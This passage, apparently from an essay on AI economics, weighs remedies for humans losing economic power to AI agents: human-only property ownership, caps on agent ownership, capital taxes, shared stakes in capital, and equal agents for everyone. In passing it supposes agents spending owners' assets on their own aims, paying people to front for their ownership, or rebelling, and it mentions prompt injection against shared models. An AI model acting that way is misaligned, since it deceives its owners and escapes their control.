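Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They suggest that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. They also suggest that people could deliberately preserve their power after their work stops providing it, as office workers go to the gym for the exercise their jobs don't give them. Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Kulveit, who expects human threats to lose their force as human labour loses its value. Both positions are speculative. A plan for democracy that relies on citizens being dangerous would also give the state a reason to control them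 more tightly.

### Remedies and what they cost

One option is to keep all property in human names. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations run by AI but owned by humans, and argues that an owner would have little reason to let an agent spend the assets on its own aims. Humans would keep legal ownership of the wealth, but an owner who doesn't understand the business may approve whatever the agent suggests. An agent could also pay somebody to lend their name. Keeping all property in human names would also rule out Assadi's proposal, which is to let agents own property so that they have something to lose by rebelling.

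Governments could instead let agents own things up to a limit. Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on AI ownership among their possible measures but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. Firms have more reason to get around a rule when the activity it forbids is more valuable, and countries without a limit could outgrow those with one. A limit per agent would also fail if agents could copy themselves. An agent that had reached its limit would gain nothing from further honest trade.

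A tax could support humans without stopping agents from getting rich. In the example where humans end up with 163 units, the other holders have 3,671. A 1% tax on those holdings would raise about 37 units a year, or 23% of what humans own. This supports Mowshowitz's view that a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable, if humans can still collect it.

A tax on capital may be difficult to collect because capital can move. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor makes all new investments in the other country and returns are 5% a year, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade. If returns are 100% a year, this takes no more than a year. They therefore think a high, progressive tax on capital would need international coordination, and they accept that the tax would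 slow growth.

The timing of a tax matters too. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, compare taxing autonomous AI systems to harvesting. Untaxed wealth can grow and yield more later, so the best rate depends on how much people value income now over income in the future. A tax heavy enough to prevent automation altogether would be much more costly. It reduces total consumption by 15% and the capital stock by 39% in the same scenario of the automation model, where poor, low-skilled households lose from automation.

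Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a stake in capital, or paying everyone an income from taxes on it. They expect income to shift towards the owners of physical equipment such as chips and robots, because that equipment will be the scarce input. Taxes on tokens, the units of text that models process, would therefore matter less over time. With shared ownership, people wouldn't depend on a yearly government decision, but some would sell or spend their stake and leave their children with nothing. Preventing that would mean restricting what people can do with their property. An income from the state avoids this problem but creates the dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues, because the government could threaten to stop paying.

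The obvious remedy for unequal bargaining is to give everybody an equally good agent. This might have removed most of the price gap in Project Deal, where the employees with Opus had no other known advantage. But somebody would have to keep paying for the newest models, and a large company could still give its agent more computing time or better market information. If everyone used the same model, a seller who found a prompt injection that worked on one customer could use it on all of them. Equal agents also wouldn't help people with no savings and no work that anyone would pay for, unless a tax or a shared stake gave them something to spend.
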